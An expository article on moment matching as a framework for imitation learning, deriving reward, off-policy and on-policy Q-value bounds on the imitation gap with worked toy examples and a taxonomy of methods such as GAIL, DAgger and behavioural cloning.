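# Moment matching as a unifying framework for imitation and apprenticeship learning

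## Imitating an expert whose reward is unknown

Moment matching is an approach to imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The learner tries to match the expert's moments, which are the expected values of a chosen set of functions of states and actions. A moment can be as simple as the average number of collisions per trip. If the set of functions contains the expert's real objective, a learner that matches every moment performs as well as the expert, even if nobody ever wrote the objective down. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues showed in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) that this description fits a large family of imitation algorithms, the oldest from the 1980s.

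The approach starts from the fact that objectives are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. In practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas a person teaching a teenager to drive demonstrates.

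*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the expert's behaviour directly and methods that infer the hidden objective behind it, called inverse reinforcement learning. Moment matching does not fit neatly into either group, because it uses a set of possible objectives but does not need to identify the true one.

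### The decision process and the imitation gap

The standard model of such a task is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. An episode lasts T steps, and T is the horizon. At step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It earns a reward r(s_t, a_t) between −1 and 1, then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. The first state comes from a fixed starting distribution. A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and running it for an episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The performance of a policy is its expected total reward:

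J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E_π averages over the trajectories that π produces, and the sum runs from step 1 to step T.

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of steps per episode at which π is in state s and takes action a. Performance is the sum of rewards weighted by this measure, J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), over all state-action pairs. It depends on the policy only through ρ_π and on the task's objective only through r, so it makes sense to compare two policies by their occupancy measures before knowing the reward.

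The value V_t^π(s) is the expected total reward from step t to the end of the episode if π acts from state s. The action value Q_t^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is fixed to a and π chooses the rest. The advantage A_t^π(s, a) = Q_t^π(s, a) − V_t^π(s) measures how much better action a is than π's usual behaviour in that state.

The imitation gap is J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy, π is the learner's, and J is expected total reward. The learner has N expert trajectories and must make this gap small without ever observing the reward.

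A toy example with a car illustrates the definitions. An episode has two steps, and the car starts in its lane. In the lane, holding course earns a reward of 1 and keeps the car there, while drifting earns 0 and puts it on the verge. On the verge, the car can steer back into the lane for 0.5 or stay where it is for 0. The expert always holds course, and would steer back if it were on the verge. The learner holds course with probability 0.9 and otherwise drifts, and on the verge it always stays.

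| State and action | Reward | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, hold | 1 | 2 | 1.71 |
| Lane, drift | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Verge, steer back | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Verge, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The expert earns 2 and the learner 1.71, so the imitation gap is 0.29.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). Each of the k features in φ takes values between 0 and 1, for instance an indicator that the car has just hit something. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected totals of the features over an episode:

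μ(π) = E_π[ Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t) ]

Because expectation is linear, J(π) = w · μ(π). Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. Then

|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1. (Abbeel and Ng's own version has an endless horizon with discounted rewards and features of states alone, but the argument is the same.)

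The final bound does not depend on the weights, so the guarantee holds for every admissible w. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the true reward, and that the guarantee does not require it to. The expert does not have to be optimal either, because the bound only compares the learner's performance with the expert's. A learner that matches a mediocre driver will therefore be about as mediocre.

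The most important assumption is that the features are the right ones. Abbeel and Ng show that performance degrades gradually if the true reward is w · φ plus a leftover term. If that term is at most e per step, it can shift each policy's total over T steps by at most eT, so the gap between the expert's total and the learner's is at most ε + 2eT. This bound is reassuring when e is tiny, but much less so when the designer has forgotten something important. For example, if no feature registers cyclists and the true reward depends heavily on them, e is large and a perfect match on the listed features guarantees little.

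### From features to any class of rewards

The reward does not have to be linear. Let F be any class of functions of states and actions that contains the true reward r. If the learner and expert have the same expected total for every f in F, they have the same expected total for r, so the imitation gap is zero. Swamy and colleagues build their framework on this observation. Because r could be any function in F, the learner matches the expert on all of them.

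Real learners match only approximately, and the same reasoning then gives a bound:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ sup over f in F of ( E_{π_E}[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] )

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. The right-hand side does not involve r, so a learner can estimate it from demonstrations and its own trajectories and then try to reduce it.

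Probability theory already had a name for this quantity. An integral probability metric (IPM) between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between their expected values over a class of functions:

D_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

Müller's *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions* introduced the term "integral probability metric" (IPM) for a family of distances that others had studied under a less intuitive name. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) notes that the absolute value makes no difference if F contains −f whenever it contains f. Dividing an occupancy measure by T turns it into a probability distribution. For such a class, the bound above therefore becomes T times the IPM between the expert's and the learner's normalised occupancies,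 and matching moments is the same task as minimising an IPM.

Abbeel and Ng's argument is the special case in which F is all functions w · φ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The largest difference in expected totals then equals ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂, which their method drives below ε. Other classes give other familiar distances. Sriperumbudur and colleagues list total variation, which comes from all functions bounded by 1, and the Wasserstein distance, which comes from functions whose values differ by no more than the distance between their inputs. The maximum mean discrepancy comes from the unit ball of a kernel's function space.

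For the toy car, let F contain every function with values between −1 and 1. The function on which learner and expert differ most, called the witness function, is +1 for holding the lane and −1 for everything else. Their expected totals under it differ by 0.29 + 0.19 + 0.10 = 0.58, twice the true gap. The bound is loose here because it must also cover a reward that is harsher than the real one and penalizes drifting and staying on the verge.

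A larger class F is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also requires the learner to match the expert in ways that may be irrelevant to the task. Müller shows that enlarging F never decreases the distance, and also notes that an IPM can be zero for two different distributions unless F is rich enough to tell all distributions apart. This is often useful in imitation. If no plausible reward depends on which of two empty lanes the car uses, the learner may use either. A zero distance between different distributions is dangerous only when F leaves out something the true reward contains, because the learner can then perform badly even though the distance is zero.

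### Behavioural cloning and the growth of small errors

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, compares actions alone. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised data set, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives the example of an expert driving laps of a track while instruments record camera images and the positions of the wheel and pedals. Any standard regression method then learns to predict the controls from the images. For policies that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, −E[ log π(a | s) ], which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did.

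Cloning can work very well, and it needs no simulator or trial and error. ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units. According to Osa and colleagues, it drove autonomously across North America.

Its weak point is that the learner trains on states the expert visited but has to act in the states it reaches itself. A learner will deviate from the expert somewhere. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists two ordinary reasons, a model too limited to reproduce the expert's decisions and a finite data set that misses some variations of the task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves a robot into a state that is unlikely in the demonstrations, where it has to act on unfamiliar observations and can make further errors that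 compound over time. *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2025) reports that in some continuous-control systems the error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system itself is stable.

The toy car's expert never leaves the lane, so the demonstrations contain no example of what to do on the verge. A cloned policy that stays on the verge therefore has the same training loss as one that steers back. Their performance differs, and the difference would be larger in a longer episode.

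Cloning can still be a good method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs, but it also cites tasks that cloning from human demonstrations solved and the competing reinforcement-learning methods did not. It attributes failures to causes such as poor coverage of the relevant states and shifts between training and deployment, rather than to supervised learning itself.

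### The performance difference lemma

How much an action error costs depends on what comes after it. The performance difference lemma makes this exact. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted rewards, and University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) sets the finite-horizon version as an exercise. For any two policies π′ and π,

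J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[ Σ_t A_t^π(s_t, a_t) ]

The left side compares whole episodes. The right side adds up per-step differences along an episode that follows π′. Each difference is how much better the action π′ takes is than π's, assuming that π chooses every action afterward.

The proof sums r(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}^π(s_{t+1}) − V_t^π(s_t) over the steps of a trajectory of π′, with the value after the last step set to zero. The sum telescopes, leaving the total reward minus V_1^π(s_1), which averages to J(π′) − J(π) over trajectories. Given the state and action at step t, the expected value of r(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}^π(s_{t+1}) is Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) by definition, so each term is on average an advantage.

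Imitation uses the lemma in both directions. Putting the expert in the role of π′ gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) − V_t^π(s_t) ) ]

This form uses the states the expert visits and scores actions by the learner's values. In the toy car, the last step is worth 0.9 to the learner in the lane and 0 on the verge. At the first step, holding course is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, drifting is worth 0, and the learner's average is 1.71. The expert holds course and gains 1.9 − 1.71 = 0.19 over the learner. At the second step it holds course again and gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. The gains sum to 0.29, which equals the difference between the expert's expected total reward and the learner's, 2 − 1.71.

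Swapping the two policies and flipping the sign gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t ( V_t^{π_E}(s_t) − Q_t^{π_E}(s_t, a_t) ) ]

This calculation uses the learner's trajectory and the expert's values. The last step is worth 1 to the expert in the lane and 0.5 on the verge, because the expert would steer back. At the first step, holding course is worth 2 and drifting is worth 0.5. The learner drifts with probability 0.1 and loses 1.5 by doing so, for an expected loss of 0.15. At the second step, the learner is in the lane with probability 0.9, where the chance of drifting adds 0.09 to the expected loss. It is on the verge with probability 0.1, where staying instead of steering back adds 0.05. The total is again 0.29.

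The two forms give the same total loss but divide it differently. The first includes the learner's failure to steer back in the learner's action values, where drifting has a value of zero because the learner will not recover. The second counts that failure as a separate error, so the loss from drifting itself includes only what the expert could not have recovered.

The two forms also require different information. The first averages over states in the demonstrations, while the second averages over the learner's own states and requires knowing what the expert would do in states the expert never visited. The choice of states matters because, as Kakade and Langford warn, advantages can be small on average over the states one policy visits and large over the states another visits. Since the reward is unknown, the action values in both forms are unknown too. Swamy and colleagues handle them as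 they handle the reward, by taking the worst case over a class of candidate functions. This gives three kinds of moment: rewards, action values at the expert's states, and action values at the learner's states.

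## Choosing which moments to match: reward, off-policy value or on-policy value

Which of the three kinds of moment a learner should match depends largely on whether it has recorded demonstrations, an environment to act in, or an expert it can query. Swamy and colleagues derive an upper bound on the imitation gap for each kind.

### Three bounds on the imitation gap

For reward moments, the unknown function is the reward r, and the bound is the earlier one for a general class of rewards, with the sign of f flipped. Let F_r be a class of functions of states and actions, with values between −1 and 1, that contains r. Assume that it also contains −f whenever it contains f, and make the same assumption for the two classes of action values further down. Then −r belongs to F_r, and

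J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ sup over f in F_r of ( E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] )

The sign flip makes f a cost for the learner to minimize. E_π is an average over the learner's own trajectories, so the learner has to act in the environment to estimate it.

The bound for off-policy Q moments starts from the performance difference lemma in the form that averages over the expert's states. With the value V written out as an average over the learner's actions, the lemma reads

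J(π_E) − J(π) = E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π(s_t)}[ Q_t^π(s_t, a) ] ) ]

Here a_t is the action the expert took, and a is an action the learner might take in the same state. The unknown function is now Q^π, the learner's own action value. Let Π be the set of policies the learner may choose from, and let F_Q contain Q^π for every π in Π and every reward in F_r. Then −Q^π is in F_Q too, and

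J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ sup over f in F_Q of E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( E_{a∼π(s_t)}[ f(s_t, a) ] − f(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Demonstrations are enough to estimate the right-hand side for any given f. The learner computes its action probabilities at each recorded state and compares them with the recorded action, without ever having to act.

On-policy Q moments come from the other direction of the lemma, which averages over the learner's states and uses the expert's action values:

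J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t ( E_{a∼π_E(s_t)}[ Q_t^{π_E}(s_t, a) ] − Q_t^{π_E}(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Let F_QE contain the expert's action values for every reward in F_r. Taking the worst case again gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ sup over f in F_QE of E_π[ Σ_t ( f(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π_E(s_t)}[ f(s_t, a) ] ) ]

This time a_t is the learner's action, and a is the action the expert would take in the same state. The expert may never have visited that state, so someone has to ask the expert what it would do there.

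Action values depend on t, because fewer steps remain later in the episode, but f has no subscript. Including the step number in the state lets f vary with t. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a separate worst-case function at each step and adds up the results.

### The payoffs and why they need rescaling

The functions in the three classes have different ranges. Those in F_r lie between −1 and 1. An action value is the sum of at most T rewards, so functions in F_Q can range from −T to T. The expert's action values also lie between −T and T, but their range may be narrower, for instance if the expert rarely collects large penalties.

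To compare the three problems, Swamy and colleagues divide functions in F_r by 2 and functions in F_Q or F_QE by 2T. Every rescaled function then lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Call the rescaled class F, whichever of the three it came from. The payoffs are averages per step:

U1(π, f) = (1/T) ( E_π[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t f(s_t, a_t) ] )

U2(π, f) = (1/T) E_{π_E}[ Σ_t ( E_{a∼π(s_t)}[ f(s_t, a) ] − f(s_t, a_t) ) ]

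U3(π, f) = (1/T) E_π[ Σ_t ( f(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π_E(s_t)}[ f(s_t, a) ] ) ]

U1 is for reward moments, U2 for off-policy Q moments and U3 for on-policy Q moments. Two values of f differ by at most 1, so every payoff lies between −1 and 1. Undoing the scaling turns the three bounds into

- J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T · sup_f U1(π, f)
- J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T² · sup_f U2(π, f)
- J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T² · sup_f U3(π, f)

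All three bounds include a factor of T from averaging over steps. The value bounds have a second factor of T, which comes from scaling action values down to the size of a single reward.

### Imitation as a game

Making the worst-case payoff small is a two-player zero-sum game. The learner picks π from Π to make U(π, f) small, and the discriminator picks f from F to make it large.

If Π contains the expert's policy π_E, the value of each game is zero. The learner can make every payoff zero by playing π_E. It cannot guarantee a negative payoff, because U is linear in f and F contains −f whenever it contains f, so the discriminator can make any negative payoff positive by switching from f to −f.

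Real learners stop short of an exact solution. Their policy class may be too small, their optimiser may stall, and they estimate the expert's moments from a finite sample. A pair (π̂, f̂) is a δ-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than δ/2 by switching alone:

sup_f U(π̂, f) − δ/2 ≤ U(π̂, f̂) ≤ inf_π U(π, f̂) + δ/2

Chaining the two inequalities gives sup_f U(π̂, f) ≤ inf_π U(π, f̂) + δ. If Π contains π_E, the infimum is at most U(π_E, f̂), which is zero, so the learner's worst-case payoff is at most δ. Substituting δ into the three bounds then limits the imitation gap. If Π does not contain π_E, the game may have a value v above zero, and the worst-case payoff is at most v + δ. Training longer reduces δ, but reducing v requires a richer policy class.

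### A worked example: the cliff

A small decision process called CLIFF illustrates the payoffs. An agent walks along a row of states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. Action a_1 takes it one state further. Action a_2 sends it over the edge into a state s_x, where the only action leads back to s_x. The reward is −1 for taking a_2, −1 for every step spent in s_x, and 0 otherwise. The expert always takes a_1 and earns 0.

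Suppose T is 10 and a learner chooses a_2 with probability 0.1 at the first step and otherwise copies the expert. With probability 0.1, it loses 1 for the wrong action and 1 on each of the nine remaining steps. Its expected total reward is −1, so the imitation gap is 1.

Now evaluate each payoff at the function given by the true reward or value.

- For U1, the function is f = −r/2. A fall adds 0.5 at each of ten steps, for a total of 5. The expected total is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and dividing by T gives U1 = 0.05.
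- For U2, the function is f = −Q^π/20. At the first step, a_2 has an action value of −10, so f is 0.5 there, while for a_1 it is 0. The learner's average exceeds the expert's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At all later states on the expert's path the two agree. Dividing 0.05 by T gives U2 = 0.005.
- For U3, the function is f = −Q^{π_E}/20. The expert could not climb out of s_x either, so a_2 again has an action value of −10, and the first step again contributes 0.05. In s_x there is only one action and hence nothing to disagree about. U3 is 0.005.

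The factor of ten is the horizon, T. Under U1, the fall counts at every step it lasts. Under U2 and U3, it counts once, at the step where the learner made the mistake, and the function that measures it is divided by 2T instead of 2. The ratio is T in every problem, because at the true moment U1 is the imitation gap divided by 2T, and U2 and U3 are the gap divided by 2T².

This is a matter of units, but it matters once a solver stops at a fixed payoff. Suppose F contains every function with values between −1/2 and 1/2. The worst-case payoffs are then twice the ones above, 0.1 for U1 and 0.01 for the other two. A solver that stops at 0.01 accepts this learner in either value game, with a gap of 1. In the reward game it has to keep training, and when it reaches 0.01 the gap is at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2. (Reaching the same payoff need not take the same effort in each game, so this alone does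 not make reward matching the better choice.)

### What each choice requires

The payoffs differ in whose states they average over, and this determines what the learner needs.

| Available to the learner | Moments to match | States where payoff is measured | Limit on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Off-policy Q | Expert's | 2T² · sup U2 |
| Demonstrations, plus the environment or an accurate simulator | Reward | Learner's and expert's, each with its own actions | 2T · sup U1 |
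| The environment and an interactive expert | On-policy Q | Learner's | 2T² · sup U3, and smaller if the expert can recover cheaply |

In Swamy's description of the car on a race track, a learner with access to the environment drives its own laps and measures how they differ from the expert's. With an interactive expert, the car records a lap, and the expert then says what they would have done at each camera image.

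Someone with both a simulator and a willing expert can match either reward moments or on-policy Q moments. On-policy Q moments are attractive when the expert can quickly recover from a single wrong action. Reward moments need less of the expert's time, but they can make the learner's search much harder because it has to consider how each action affects everything that follows.

The learner must also be able to compute f on the data it has. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks where the expert's reward depends on a context hidden from the learner. The reward and value functions take that context as an input, so the learner cannot evaluate them and therefore cannot play the game directly, even with full access to the environment.

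### What the function classes must contain

The bounds hold only if the class contains the right function. A class of rewards is easier to write down than either class of action values because it only has to describe the task, while a class of action values must also describe how the environment responds to actions and how whoever acts afterward behaves.

In the toy car, suppose the learner holds course in the lane with probability p and steers back from the verge with probability q. At the first step, holding course has value 1 + p and drifting has value 0.5q. F_Q must therefore contain a different function for every p and q the learner might adopt during training. For this reward, F_QE must contain only the function with the expert's values, which are 2 for holding course and 0.5 for drifting. If drifting sometimes left the car in its lane, all of these values would change, but the reward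 function would not. Swamy (2026) therefore warns in *Efficient Interactive Learning* that F_Q can be far more complex than F_r. When Π contains the expert's policy, F_QE is a subset of F_Q.

Rewards are not always the easiest thing to match. Viano and colleagues studied how much data a learner needs if it can represent only a given object. In their family of two-step problems, the learner knows the reward function exactly. Even if it may also query the expert, any algorithm needs a number of interactions proportional to the number of states divided by ε to guarantee a gap of at most ε on the whole family. The learner knows from the reward which second states are good, but it has to find out state by state which first action leads to them.

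This is consistent with the bound with U1, which applies to any policy whose reward moments match. But a small class of rewards does not guarantee that such a policy is easy to find. Viano and colleagues expect that a learner also needs either some way to represent the dynamics or an environment whose structure makes the dynamics easy to learn.

On-policy Q moments do better on this test. With an interactive expert, the class only needs to contain the expert's action value. Viano and colleagues prove this with an algorithm called OVI, which plays the on-policy Q game one step of the episode at a time. It learns what to do at step 1 and fixes that part of the policy. It then runs the policy to collect states for step 2, asks the expert for actions there, and repeats this process until the end of the episode. At each step, the discriminator picks the candidate action value that scores the expert's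 actions furthest above the learner's, and the learner shifts probability towards actions with a high score. Changing the policy at early steps changes which states come later, so OVI fixes the early steps first to ensure that the distribution of states stays fixed while the learner and discriminator compete. The number of expert queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and does not depend on the number of states.

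Viano and colleagues show that a learner with only demonstrations cannot, in general, use F_QE in place of F_Q, although F_QE is smaller and easier to specify. One of their examples has three states, two steps and two candidate action values. Two actions at the first step are equally good for the expert, who always takes the same one. A policy that chooses actions by their value must give both the same probability, so half the time the learner reaches a state that no demonstration covers, where the expert would know what to do and the learner does not. For some problem in the family, the performance gap between expert and learner is at least 1/4, however many demonstrations there are.

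The off-policy bound avoids this by using the learner's own action values, which reflect that the learner would be lost. However, the function class must then contain Q^π for every policy the learner passes through. Making the class bigger may not help, because in many algorithms the policies come from the value functions, so adding functions also adds policies whose action values the class must contain. Viano and colleagues therefore regard this requirement as a hidden restriction on the environment's dynamics. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, behavioural cloning remains a sound option and needs none of these value functions.

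### Where known methods belong

In all three games, the largest payoff over F is an integral probability metric. For U1 it compares the learner's state-action pairs with the expert's. For U2 it compares the learner's actions with the expert's at the expert's states, and for U3 it does the same at the learner's states. Some imitation methods minimise exactly such a metric, while others with the same access requirements measure disagreement differently and so solve a related game.

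Several methods match reward moments with functions that are linear in fixed features, as Abbeel and Ng did. Maximum margin planning searches for a reward under which the expert's plan scores higher than every alternative by a margin. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the expert's feature totals and selects the most random policy that does so. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a neural network, called the discriminator, to classify state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) uses no discriminator and gives the learner a constant reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for its own.

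Behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, a method that estimates a divergence between learner and expert from recorded data, match off-policy Q moments. Two older interactive methods, DAgger and AggreVaTe, match on-policy Q moments. DAgger runs the learner, has the expert label the states it reached with actions, and refits the policy to all the labels collected so far. AggreVaTe uses the expert's action values as feedback instead of action labels. Swamy and colleagues introduce AdRIL for reward moments, AdVIL for off-policy Q moments and DAeQuIL for on-policy Q moments.

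| Method | Moments | Functions compared | Integral probability metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Reward | Linear in features | Yes |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Reward | Linear in features | Yes, with an entropy term |
| Maximum margin planning | Reward | Linear in features | Related, with a margin term |
| GAIL | Reward | Classifier network | Related (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
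| SQIL | Reward | One fixed reward | Related |
| AdRIL | Reward | Kernel functions | Yes |
| Behavioural cloning | Off-policy Q | One fixed loss | Related (Kullback–Leibler divergence, for log loss) |
| ValueDICE | Off-policy Q | Network | Related (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
| AdVIL | Off-policy Q | Network | Yes |
| DAgger | On-policy Q | One fixed loss | Related |
| AggreVaTe | On-policy Q | The expert's true action value | Related |
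| DAeQuIL | On-policy Q | Network | Yes, but over past learners' states |
| OVI | On-policy Q | Candidate action values | Yes |

Swamy argues that methods with a fixed loss fall under the same bounds, because they amount to using a discriminator class with only one function. This argument is incomplete, since such a class contains the true reward or action value only by chance, and matching the wrong function guarantees nothing.

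For behavioural cloning with log loss, there is a way to repair the argument. Let KL be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's at the expert's states, which is the amount by which the learner's expected log loss exceeds the expert's own. Functions in F vary by at most 1, so at each state the difference in expected f is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. (Total variation here means the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions.) Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the divergence. Averaging over states gives

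sup_f U2(π, f) ≤ √(KL / 2)

An excess log loss of 0.02 per step therefore keeps the worst-case payoff below 0.1 for every function in F, whatever the true action value is. Log loss belongs in the taxonomy because it limits the payoff for all bounded functions at once.

SQIL has no such protection. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a degenerate version of AdRIL that never updates its discriminator. They note that, as a result, SQIL has no guarantee on the quality of its solution and needs early stopping.

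DAgger fits the policy to states from all previous rounds, whereas the game with U3 measures the learner at the states its current policy visits. This difference does not matter if Π contains the expert's policy, which has zero error on any collection of states. Otherwise, as Swamy notes, DAgger does not strictly solve the on-policy Q game. To keep the bound, some single policy in Π must match the expert closely on every distribution of states that policies in Π can produce. DAeQuIL also uses past states and needs the same condition. Solving the game directly would only require a policy that matches the expert on the states that policy visits, but the learner would have to collect new trajectories after every small update.

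AggreVaTe needs the expert's true action values, which are usually unavailable in imitation learning. With these values, the learner doesn't have to guard against a worst-case function. Viano and colleagues point out that a learner that never observes rewards has no obvious way to estimate these values, even if it can query the expert for actions without limit.

### Demonstrations without actions

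A video of someone performing a task shows the states but usually not the exact actions. That rules out U2 and any reward function that depends on the action. For this case, Swamy and colleagues describe a mixed class that puts value functions into the payoff for reward moments.

The derivation again starts from the performance difference lemma over the expert's states. Along the learner's own trajectories, Q^π and V^π have the same average, so adding one and subtracting the other changes nothing:

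J(π_E) − J(π) = ( E_{π_E}[ Σ_t Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π[ Σ_t Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) ] ) + ( E_π[ Σ_t V_t^π(s_t) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σ_t V_t^π(s_t) ] )

Each bracket compares a total over the learner's trajectories with the same total over the expert's, as U1 does. If F contains both kinds of value function, each divided by 2T, the gap is at most 4T² · sup_f U1(π, f).

The bracket with V^π depends only on states. The bracket with Q^π also depends only on states if the reward depends on the state alone, because Q_t^π(s_t, a_t) is then r(s_t) plus the expected value of the next state, and its average depends only on the states along the trajectory. If the reward depends on actions, matching V^π does not control the whole gap. In a one-step task, for example, every policy starts from the same distribution of states, so it matches perfectly whatever actions it takes.

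Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, assume a setting where this condition holds. The cost arises only at the end of the episode and depends only on the final observation. A learner could in principle match that cost directly, but it would then get no feedback on earlier steps. Value functions of state provide some feedback on those steps because they measure how promising each intermediate state is.

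Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL) trains a separate policy for each step, from first to last. For step t, it runs the policies already trained, takes a uniformly random action and records the next state. It weights each sample by the number of actions times the probability that a candidate policy would have chosen that action, so that the weighted samples represent the candidate policy. The discriminator selects the value function on which these next states differ most from the expert's states at step t + 1, and FAIL trains the policy to minimize that difference.

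Sun and colleagues assume that the candidate policies and value functions include the expert's at each step. With high probability, the policy learned for one step then comes within ε of the smallest achievable difference, using a number of samples proportional to |A| log(|Π_t| |F_{t+1}|) / ε², where |A| is the number of actions, Π_t is the set of candidate policies for step t and F_{t+1} is the set of candidate value functions for the next step. This bound does not depend on the number of possible observations, which matters when each observation is a camera image. The smallest achievable difference is small only if the earlier policies have brought the learner to states similar to the expert's, so a poor match at one step makes it harder to match the expert at the next.

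## How matching error becomes lost performance

A solver for an imitation game stops with some matching error left. How much performance the learner can lose from this error depends on which moments it matched. Swamy and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss for each of the three games and construct learners to show how large the loss can be.

### Upper bounds for an approximate equilibrium

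Suppose Π contains the expert's policy and the solver returns an ε-approximate equilibrium, so that the learner's worst-case payoff is at most ε. Substituting this into the earlier bound for reward moments gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T · sup_f U1(π, f) ≤ 2εT

and for off-policy Q moments

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T² · sup_f U2(π, f) ≤ 2εT²

The same argument gives 2εT² for on-policy Q moments, but this bound does not account for how quickly the expert could repair a mistake. The recoverability constant H bounds how much total reward one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. Before rescaling, the value of a function in F_QE at any action therefore differs from its average over the expert's actions by at most H. Rescaling divides this difference by 2T, so U3 lies between −H/(2T) and H/(2T).

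Swamy and colleagues assume that the solver's error is proportional to the range of the payoff. A solver with accuracy ε leaves an error of ε if payoffs run from −1 to 1, and an error of εH/(2T) in the on-policy game. Therefore

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2T² · εH/(2T) = εHT

H is at most 2T, and at that value the bound is again 2εT². A smaller H gives a better bound only under the assumption about the solver. If the solver instead stops at a payoff of 0.001 whatever the range, the guarantee is 2εT² for any H.

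Counting mistakes gives εHT without any assumption about a solver. If the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses a wrong action on a fraction ε of the steps in its own trajectories, it makes εT mistakes per episode on average. By the performance difference lemma, each costs at most H. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved this version in the paper that introduced DAgger, with a constant u in place of H. For a learner with error rate ε at the expert's states, they give a bound of T²ε. (Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which removes the factor of 2.)

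This example evaluates the bounds at T = 100 and ε = 0.001. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 200.

| Moments matched | Upper bound | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2εT | 0.2 |
| Off-policy Q | 2εT² | 20 |
| On-policy Q, H = 1 | εHT | 0.1 |
| On-policy Q, H = 100 | εHT | 10 |

### Lower bounds from the cliff

Swamy and colleagues use CLIFF to show that losses of this order occur. In CLIFF, a learner that takes one wrong action loses 1 unit of reward on every remaining step. If the learner takes a wrong action with probability p at the first step and otherwise copies the expert, its imitation gap is pT. The games differ in how large p can be before the payoff exceeds ε.

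Let F contain every function with values between −1/2 and 1/2. If the learner falls with probability p, the worst-case payoff is p under U1, which counts the fall at every step it lasts, and p/T under U2, which counts it only once. With a payoff of ε, the learner can therefore fall with probability ε and lose εT in the reward game, or fall with probability εT and lose εT² in the off-policy game.

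With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first learner falls in one episode out of 1,000 and loses 0.1 on average, while the second falls in one out of ten and loses 10 on average. Both are valid outputs of the solver because either learner, paired with half its worst-case function, satisfies the equilibrium inequalities.

These losses are half the upper bounds. If F contains only the rescaled true function and its negative, every difference is half as large, so the learner can fall twice as often. The losses are then 0.2 and 20, equal to the upper bounds.

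For on-policy Q moments, Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound of order εT by reusing the learner that falls with probability ε. Swamy lists the same lower bound in his 2026 thesis. The upper bound is εHT, so the published bounds differ by a factor of H.

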